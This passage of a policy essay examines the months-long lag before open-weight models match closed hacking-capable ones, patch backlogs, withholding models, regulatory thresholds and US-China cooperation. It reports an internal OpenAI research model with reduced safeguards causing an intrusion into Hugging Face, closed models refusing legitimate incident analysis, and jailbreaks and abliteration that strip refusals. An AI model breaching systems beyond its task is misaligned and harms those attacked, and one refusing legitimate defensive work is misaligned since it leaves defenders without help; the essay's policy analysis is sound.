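### Rivals, downloads and home computers

The lag of four to seven months matters for harms that require an open-weight model. Other harms can occur earlier or later.

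Some accidents can occur before any release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. OpenAI investigated and found that the main cause was one of its own internal research models, which it was testing with reduced safeguards. Even a long lag gives governments no time to prepare for an accident like this, because the lag begins only when the leading developer releases its model.

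For harms that people can cause through a company's service, the relevant lag is the one between leading companies, which can be just weeks. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. If a government persuades one company to restrict a dangerous ability, it has about that long to reach an agreement with the next. The 30-day review is longer than 16 days, so a second company's model could be under review or on sale before the government had finished reviewing the first.

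The open-weight lag is the relevant one for attackers who need to avoid a developer's safeguards. They don't need to own powerful computers, because other companies host open-weight models and charge by use. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running K3, which is more than most individuals can afford. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox in a test environment, and none of the providers they used, including Z.ai, blocked them.

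A host can still keep records and ban customers if it chooses to, but that last check disappears when a model runs on a home computer. Its loss matters most for people whose requests would draw attention even without a successful attack, such as someone asking for help with a biological weapon.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year. If that still holds, a home computer could run a model as capable as Mythos Preview by about April 2027. But Epoch AI's list of studies contains no newer estimate, and this one covers general performance. It may not apply to hacking, where the biggest recent gains have been on long, complicated tasks.

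More recent evidence is mixed. In June 2026, Simon Mattias Koser, a co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told R&D World that a small model couldn't yet find security flaws on its own. Z.ai has since published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 with 320 billion parameters. Even if each parameter takes only half a byte, the weights fill 160 gigabytes, several times the memory of the largest consumer graphics cards. The software developer jyn estimates in *a year to fix security* that running a fast, cheap GLM model takes hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000. A small criminal group could afford that, but an ordinary home computer would not be enough.

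### Repairs take longer than the lag

Finding a software flaw protects users only once someone has fixed it and they have installed the fix. Project Glasswing provides the best evidence on how long this takes, because Anthropic publishes counts of the flaws its models have found in open-source software.

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97 of them, according to a message by the software engineer Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of these reports and patched 629 of the flaws (Anthropic, 2026).

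| Date | Reported | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The number of unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Over that period, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched a little over three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic reported no more.

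The real backlog is smaller, though. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. Maintainers may also decide a flaw is too minor to fix. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Anthropic may also miss some patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

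*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from Garrity's employer, the security company VulnCheck, gives a much bleaker figure of 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, or 0.6%. That percentage is a poor measure of how quickly maintainers work, because most of the findings are unchecked candidates that Anthropic hasn't reported to anyone. The 217 comes from Anthropic's public list of individual findings, which shows far fewer fixes than its dashboard. Garrity had noticed the same mismatch in September, when the list showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. But even by the dashboard's higher count, most of the reported flaws remain unpatched.

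Anthropic's counts also cover only open-source software. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can't see when partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix flaws in their own products. Those repairs may be much faster. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, for example, a single Firefox release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic reported in May that businesses using Claude Opus 4.7 to check their own code had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

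These organisations employ people to repair their own code, but much open-source software depends on volunteers. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. The security team that handles flaw reports for many JavaScript projects stopped all work from 17 September to 6 October to rest. Gascón (2026) says in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on that software.

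In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That is much shorter than a lag of four months, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the flaws that are taking longest.

Users then need time to install the patch. By convention, researchers publish a flaw's details 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that is sooner. A flaw that takes two weeks to patch needs about two months, not counting the time to check and report it. If the lag is four months, researchers have to report such a flaw within the first two months, or within the first month if the flaw needs the full 90 days.

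Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because the changed code shows where the flaw was and anyone who hasn't installed the update is still exposed. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix because some users update slowly (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). This secrecy offers less protection once a model can work out the flaw from the fix.

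According to Ament and colleagues, GLM-5.3 needed under two days for each of its attacks on Firefox, which sends updates every week. But the Firefox work cost over $100,000 in total, including preparation, and similar attacks on Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about as much. They recommend keeping each fix private until it is ready to ship, and shipping fixes faster.

Better models speed up the search for software flaws, but the slow steps are checking reports, writing patches and getting users to install them. Defenders can therefore be busy throughout the lag and still be unprepared when it ends. A longer lag would help with all of these steps. A government could also help by arranging for more paid maintainers, which doesn't require controlling anyone's model.

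### Who withholding delays

The lag shows when an ability becomes public, but some people get it earlier and others take longer to use it. Commey's paper models these differences to study when a developer should withhold a model.

The model has three groups. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can get a similar ability by stealing an AI model's weights, distilling it, buying access through intermediaries or using a foreign model. Unskilled attackers mostly have to wait until someone releases a model to the public. The third group is the many defenders who were not chosen for early access. They can also look for substitutes, but they often have less money than skilled attackers and must stay within the law.

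Commey assumes that skilled attackers and defenders each have a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute while the developer withholds its model. If a group finds substitutes at rate λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability that it has one after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

The example values are 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If the developer withholds the model for a year, the groups end up as follows:

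| Group | Has a substitute after a year | Would gain from immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Unskilled attackers | close to 0% | close to 100 points |

In this example, withholding the model delays unskilled attackers most, then defenders, and skilled attackers least, because skilled attackers find substitutes faster. Whether withholding is worthwhile depends on how much damage unskilled attackers would do with the model, how much defenders would achieve with it, and how bad it would be to lose the ability to recall it. Commey shows that if unskilled attackers would do enough damage, withholding the model is better than releasing it, no matter how quickly skilled attackers find substitutes.

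Project Glasswing resembles another policy in the model, in which the developer gives selected defenders a head start before public release. The head start works if defenders put protection in place before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the public gets the model. If defenders finish at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

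where λ is now the skilled attackers' rate. A long head start can still be nearly useless. If defenders need two years on average and attackers find a substitute in three months on average, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. Making it last forever would barely help, because attackers usually finish first.

The formula can also show how much a longer lag helps, if the arrival of an equally capable open-weight model counts as the public release. With Commey's example values, selected defenders take 4.8 months on average to finish repairs, and the chance of success is 50% with a four-month lag and 63% with a seven-month lag. With the same values, halving the repair time would help more than those three extra months, raising the chance of success to 72% with a four-month lag.

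Those values are illustrations, not measurements. Commey lists six things that nobody has measured:

- how long skilled attackers take to get an adequate substitute
- how long defenders take, and what it costs them
- how long it takes to turn access to a model into working protection
- how many attackers could act only after a public release, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra protection a wider group of defenders would produce, and how the cost of protection compares with the cost of attack
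- how often a company's safeguards block legitimate security work, and how long it takes to get permission

The release lag measures none of these. A spy agency could steal a closed model in the first week, while a small hospital might not use that model or its open-weight equivalent for years.

Hugging Face's investigation of the July intrusion offers some evidence on the last item. The team had more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker to analyse. The closed models it tried first refused to process them because the records contained real attack commands, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This is a single case, and Hugging Face didn't report how long the refusals delayed the analysis.

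A user with enough skill can remove an open-weight model's refusals, but Commey argues that refusals can still deter people who don't know how to remove them or don't try. In the example values, refusals are assumed to prevent 62% of misuse by unskilled attackers. GLM-5.3's refusals may prevent much less. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got around them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the test. These results aren't directly comparable with the 62% figure, because they measure how often an attempt succeeds, and some unskilled attackers would give up after the first refusal.

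The model's main weakness for estimating preparation time is that it treats skilled attackers' and defenders' searches for substitutes as independent, although one open-weight release can give both groups a substitute on the same day. The model also treats a substitute as either adequate or not, but K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks and has not been shown to build equally good exploits.

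A government also cannot use the model to decide which policy to choose. Commey compared four policies (keeping an AI model closed, giving defenders a head start, and publishing the weights with or without safeguards) under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the AI model closed was best in 18% of them, but that share fell to 8% with a narrower range of assumptions and rose to 32% with a wider one. The list of unmeasured quantities is more useful, since a developer that says it is giving defenders more time could be asked to estimate them.

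### Does Europe have six months?

CEPS argued on 17 June 2026 that Europe had six months to regulate, which was its estimate of the lag between a closed model and an open-weight equivalent. That estimate of the lag was quite good for Mythos Preview. Six months from the model's announcement ended on 7 October, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights four weeks later.

It was too generous as a deadline for regulators. CEPS published its article 71 days after the announcement, and a reader who started counting from publication would have expected the time to run until 17 December. But K3.1 Pro's weights appeared 140 days, or about four and a half months, after the announcement. GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits but is weaker than Mythos Preview, was due for download after ten weeks.

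The article also gives a much longer estimate. In its pessimistic scenario, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos appears "within 18 months", before regulators are ready. K3.1 Pro arrived in less than a third of that time. If the normal lag is six months, it is hard to see why 18 months should count as pessimistic.

CEPS argues that the EU's AI Act already covers most of what is needed but that Europe lacks the means to enforce it. It doesn't propose passing a new law in six months. It wants the EU's AI Office to test models' hacking abilities itself instead of relying on what developers report, and it wants obligations for sites that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face.

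The first proposal could start quickly, because other governments' institutes have tested models in between a week and about a month. Building a team that can do this takes longer, and the EU would also need access to closed models, which its cybersecurity agency waited weeks to get. Obligations for distribution sites could take much longer if they require new legislation, and they wouldn't apply to copies saved elsewhere.

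Six months was therefore a realistic period for using existing powers, but not for creating new ones. Europe would also have more chances, because each stronger closed model, such as Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra, starts a new lag. A testing team that wasn't ready for Mythos Preview could still be ready for later ones.

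## Designing rules when others can soon follow

A rule that works for OpenAI can fail for Moonshot, even if their models are equally good at hacking. OpenAI matched an early version of Mythos Preview within 16 days, but it controlled its own model, so the US government could still deal with the company. Moonshot took seven months, but once K3.1 Pro's weights were online, no government could withdraw the copies.

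When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy ideas depend on a few companies controlling the dangerous models. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but official tests support his concern.

### How followers respond to harmful requests

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests CAISI gave it for help with hacking, each of which had a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, which gave it up to 300 turns to build an exploit.

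The difference is probably how openly a request states its purpose, and an attacker can leave the purpose out. Developers can't solve this by making models refuse all such work, because security teams also build exploits to show that a flaw is real.

GLM-5.2 did worse in SaferAI's tests, refusing none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks, which covered knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. The Next Web reported these results secondhand from TechCrunch, so the exact wording of the tasks isn't clear. The results agree with CAISI's exploit tests but not with its tests of openly malicious requests.

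CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build exploits or attack a simulated network.

CAISI ran these safeguard tests on American models with their public filters switched on. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without any filters that Z.ai may use on its own service. The comparison may understate the safeguards on Z.ai's service, but it is a realistic test of misuse because an attacker can download the weights too.

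An attacker can also remove the refusals that remain. One method, abliteration, finds the internal pattern that accompanies refusals and deletes it from the weights. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

Closed models have weak safeguards too. The research group Far.ai tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 and found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request, according to The Next Web. However, Google and xAI can fix the models their customers use.

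### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai was more cautious with its next model. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. In the meantime, according to Axios, only selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments for this work. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It published the weights on 28 August.

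*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that both sides of the debate over open weights could cite this episode in their favour. Z.ai recognised a danger and acted without a law requiring it to. But its restrictions were temporary, while OpenAI and Anthropic continue to require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

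It's hard to tell what the delay achieved. In its model card for GLM-5.3, Z.ai writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" but reports no safety-test results. Anthropic's researchers later got round the model's refusals in most simulated attempts, so any improvement to the refusals was limited. The two-week delay was also only about as long as maintainers need to patch a typical serious flaw, and users then still have to install the patch.

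The licence adds little protection. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer GLM-5.3 as a service, according to 凤凰网. That covers the largest cloud companies, but a criminal is more likely to look for a small host that does little to check its customers.

### Thresholds that followers fall below

Existing laws place their heaviest duties on developers with high revenue or very large training runs. Recent followers fall below most of these thresholds:

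| Rule | Trigger | Position of recent followers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| California's SB 53, full duties | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | K2.5 is far below; Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, fullest duties | Above $500 million in annual revenue | Z.ai is below |
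| US voluntary scheme | The developer volunteers | Reportedly leaves out open-weight models |

CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continues, revenue will reach $420 million in 2027 and pass $500 million in 2028, two years after GLM-5.3. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its fullest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so Z.ai could publish several more models before those duties apply to it.

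California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also has lighter duties for developers with less revenue, who must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents within 15 days. But these duties, too, apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. K2.5 took about a seventeenth of that. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, so the threshold can miss a leading model as well as a follower. A state agency must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

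GLM-5.3 probably falls short too. It uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token, and a common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six operations per active parameter per token. To reach 10²⁶ operations, Z.ai would need to pre-train it on

10²⁶ / (6 × 4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 420 trillion tokens,

which is far more than any published training run has used. Reaching the EU's 10²⁵ would take about 42 trillion.

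The EU's threshold only creates a presumption, so a model below it can still be covered. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission designate such a model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The developer of a designated model must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. The Commission could therefore designate a model like K2.5, but it would have to notice and assess the model first, which would use up part of the lag.

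These thresholds were a reasonable way to spare small companies and universities when only expensive models were dangerous. Falling training costs have weakened the link between a model's cost and its danger. If training becomes ten times as efficient every year, a developer that matches the leading model seven months later needs only about a quarter of the compute. A threshold set just below the compute used for the leader's model would not cover the follower's model.

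The US scheme has a different problem. The Next Web describes it as a review of certain closed models that reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far. Even if the US government extended it to open models, a Chinese company would have little reason to volunteer. China's own rules for generative AI cover services offered to its public, and Commey notes that they give Chinese authorities no power to recall copies of a model held abroad.

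### Restricting one company's model

*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that by July 2026, people in Washington were asking how tightly to control access to leading American models and whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the US. The US government had already restricted access to two leading American models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with an order in June. CEPS described the order as taking both models offline worldwide, while *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* says it limited them to US citizens and that Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5.

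While one company is the only one with a dangerous ability, restricting that company restricts the ability completely. No other approach works as fast.

Z.ai gave its subscribers GLM-5.2 the next day, a Saturday. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) thought the company wanted to exploit anger at Anthropic, which had put undisclosed limits on how AI researchers could use its models. Customers who had lost access to Fable 5 could now switch to a Chinese model for everyday programming.

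GLM-5.2 didn't match Mythos 5's ability to build exploits, though. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released about a month after Mythos 5, scored 76.5%. An order that applied only to Anthropic would have kept this level of exploit-building off the market for about a month.

It would also have penalised a company for being first, and a developer that expects such treatment has a reason to search less thoroughly for dangerous abilities in its models. A government can reduce both problems by treating the order as temporary and applying the same terms to the next company that reaches the same level.

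### Clauses that let companies relax their safeguards

AI companies' own safety policies require stronger safeguards at each ability threshold, as Zhang describes. Some also allow a company to relax its safeguards if a rival doesn't strengthen its own.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company has since revised, had a similar clause, under which Anthropic would have acknowledged the danger publicly and pressed the US government to act.

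The reasoning behind such clauses depends on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what people can already do. If anyone can download a model that builds exploits, a closed model that refuses to build them may inconvenience defenders and stop few attackers.

If the lag is short, a company can probably use such a clause while its model is still on sale. Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one after five months, and the closed model's developer then relaxes its filters. A second company can point to both models and relax its own. Open-weight developers can then argue that even cautious companies allow requests they used to block, and use that to justify spending less time testing their next release. Each step adds little risk to what is already available, but the total keeps growing. If every new release may be 10% riskier than the last and a company releases a model every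 49 days, the permitted risk doubles in a year.

The chain is weaker if companies apply the clauses strictly. By the time a follower catches up, the leader usually has a stronger model, and nobody has matched its extra abilities. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, which might justify relaxing filters on that kind of attack, but not on exploits for well-defended browsers. A company that relied on a general index instead could claim a match much sooner.

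A company that wants to relax its safeguards has an interest in finding that a rival has caught up. An independent test of the specific ability, such as AISI's comparison of K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, would be better evidence of that than either company's own results. California's law requires large developers to publish and explain any major change to their safety policies within 30 days, but it doesn't stop them from making the change.

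### Rules triggered by measured ability

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to Clark, the body would develop tests that would help define which models count as frontier models. At first, companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, the government could make them compulsory.

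A rule based on test results would cover GLM-5.3 despite Z.ai's low revenue and modest compute. It would also catch sudden improvements. Z.ai more than doubled the model's ExploitBench score by changing only the later stage of training, a larger gain than the company had expected.

Choosing the test is difficult because the same model could be above the threshold on one test and below it on another. GLM-5.3, for example, was slightly ahead of Mythos 5 on CyberGym but far behind it on ExploitBench. A good result also doesn't prove that a model is harmless. Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

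Regulators could use several tests and apply the rule to any model that completes an attack in at least one of them. Kimi K3 took full control in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks but completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts, so it would have triggered this rule but not one based on ExploitBench alone. Using several tests will sometimes burden a model that is less dangerous than it looks, but that seems acceptable if the first consequence is only further testing.

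A fixed ability threshold will also cover more developers as training gets cheaper. If training becomes ten times more efficient each year, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1 million two years later. By then, several open-weight models may have the same ability, and restricting one more would achieve little. Commey argues that two equally capable models can therefore need different release policies, and would reopen a release decision when new foreign weights appear or running costs fall sharply.

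Testing every important model isn't especially expensive. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article by a former State Department official, estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong CAISI that regularly tests Chinese models. Decisions may take longer than tests. The former official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months, so a legal deadline for publishing results would help.

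None of this gives a government power over a foreign developer. The government can test a Chinese model and warn defenders as soon as the weights are public, but by then it is too late to prevent the release.

### Conditions on publishing weights

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish an advanced model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. More dangerous models would get more restricted releases. The reason to act before publication is that the developer loses control of the weights afterward.

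Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it fine-tuned them as an attacker might and tested the results. This is the right kind of test for open weights because it shows what a determined user could turn the downloaded model into. In 2019, OpenAI waited 264 days, or about nine months, after announcing GPT-2 before publishing its largest version. A similar wait today would be longer than the four to seven months other developers take to match a leading model.

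A less burdensome condition is to require developers to keep ordinary refusals in the models they publish. Publishing weights with refusals was the best policy in 44% of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions that Commey tested, compared with 7% for publishing them without refusals. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they show only that refusals can be worth keeping even though users can remove them.

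The main weakness of any condition set by one country is that developers elsewhere can ignore it. If the US restricted only its own open-weight developers, users would turn to Chinese models. Zhang notes that governments recognise limits on publication as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for deciding when to impose them.

Just Security's article opposes an immediate ban on Chinese models, because a ban can't recall copies that are already out and would look arbitrary without published evidence. It recommends testing the models, setting standards, and then using Commerce Department powers to stop American companies from hosting those that fail. The department used these powers against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024.

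Rules for hosts could make a difference for the largest models, since running K3 well takes at least 64 specialised chips. But a foreign host could ignore them, and the rules would matter less as small models improve. The article's aims also go well beyond safety. It calls for the US to "degrade China's AI developers", and some of its proposed standards concern political bias, so other countries might reasonably doubt that the tests were neutral.

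Hugging Face's response to the July breach gives advocates of open weights a strong example. After closed models refused to analyse the attacker's actions, GLM-5.2 helped the team find out which passwords and keys were affected. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the sensitive records never left the company.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack could stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls that overstated. Papadatos says a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, but a hospital can't. Hugging Face employs AI experts who can set up a large model in an emergency, which few hospitals could do. As Commey notes, nobody has compared GLM-5.2 with another tool on the same records, so its exact contribution is unknown.

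The case is still good evidence that refusals in closed models can harm defenders. Hugging Face recommends keeping safeguards on commercial services and having a vetted model ready to run privately. Commey suggests that AI companies could instead give identified emergency teams special access, log everything they do and review it afterwards. That would preserve some of the benefit without publishing weights, but small organisations might not qualify, and the teams that did would have to send their records to another company.

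GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier in hacking and was good enough for this work. Defenders who need a private model may therefore lose little if developers wait some months before publishing their most dangerous models. They would lose much more from a permanent ban.

### Slowing the followers

Controls on chips and distillation can lengthen the lag, which gives every other policy more time. With a four-month lag, the US review scheme would have been in place for only four days before another developer caught up.

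US officials believe followers have relied on both chips and distillation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot used advanced chips in Thailand and answers from Fable 5 to build K3, according to Just Security. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, didn't respond, and the suggestion remains unproven.

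Chip controls can slow a developer's next model but can't stop it from publishing one it has already trained. They also leave American open-weight developers free to catch up, and will matter less if China learns to make enough chips itself.

A company that wants to stop rivals from copying its model through distillation has to look for suspicious patterns in its customers' requests, and it may hide or block information that honest researchers need. Still, both kinds of control can gain months when governments need weeks to act, though the extra time reduces harm only if someone uses it to prepare.

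### Strengthening defences during the lag

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time before an ability becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should use this time to make society harder to attack. Permanently preventing an ability from spreading would require ever more intrusive control, because more people can afford to build a model that has it each year.

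*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) takes a similar view, calling societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Repaired software resists attackers whether they use Mythos 5, K3.1 Pro or no AI at all. A government can pay for repairs without measuring the lag precisely or persuading China to do anything.

The difficulty is that defenders move slowly. Open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by early November. Kapoor and his co-authors expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Slow change would help defenders if criminals were equally slow, but a small gang can adopt a new model faster than a hospital can replace its software.

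Governments can work on speeding up the slowest steps. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws found with AI, checks and ranks them, and passes them to government and critical-infrastructure defenders. Commey notes that Gold Eagle has begun collecting and ranking reports, but that the announcement included no results on repair times. If the checking works, maintainers should receive fewer false alarms, though they will still need people to write the patches.

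Commey also suggests tying a head start for defenders to results, such as tested patches and the share of important software covered, instead of a fixed number of months. This would show whether the chosen defenders were using their access well. But it can't make a follower wait, so a developer that missed its targets might have to choose between releasing the model anyway and holding it back while a rival releases a similar one.

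Defences are harder to build against biological threats than against hacking. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, but vaccines and outbreak monitoring take much longer. A lag of a few months might be enough to tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders, for example, but not to prepare for every pathogen that a model might help someone make. The case for limiting publication is therefore stronger for models with dangerous biological abilities than for those that are only good at hacking.

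### Agreement between the US and China

The Chinese government has more influence over Z.ai and Moonshot than any other government does. If it required them to test dangerous models before publishing the weights, it could close a gap that American and European laws can't.

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. Axios reported in September 2026 that the US had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) notes that Trump gave no details. China's account said AI should remain "always under human control". Neither statement commits anyone to testing open-weight models.

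China also has reasons to restrict open weights as little as possible. Xi has supported them publicly, and they bring Chinese companies users and influence around the world. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. The US also makes cooperation harder by trying to slow the companies whose help it needs. Just Security reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions on Chinese firms that distil American models.

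A narrow agreement might still suit both China and the United States, since criminals with an open-weight model can attack Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones. The two governments could agree on a minimum wait between announcing a dangerous model and publishing its weights, during which both countries' institutes would test it. Z.ai has already voluntarily accepted a two-week wait. A 90-day wait would lengthen the lag by about as much as strict chip controls would by 2030 if China's chip production grows quickly.

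Compliance would be fairly easy to check because anyone can see when a company posts its weights, whereas limits on training would require inspectors in data centres. Governments would still have to agree on which models count as dangerous, and a leak could end the wait early. The rule would also have to bind American developers such as Amazon. Otherwise, China would be asking its companies to give up users to American competitors.
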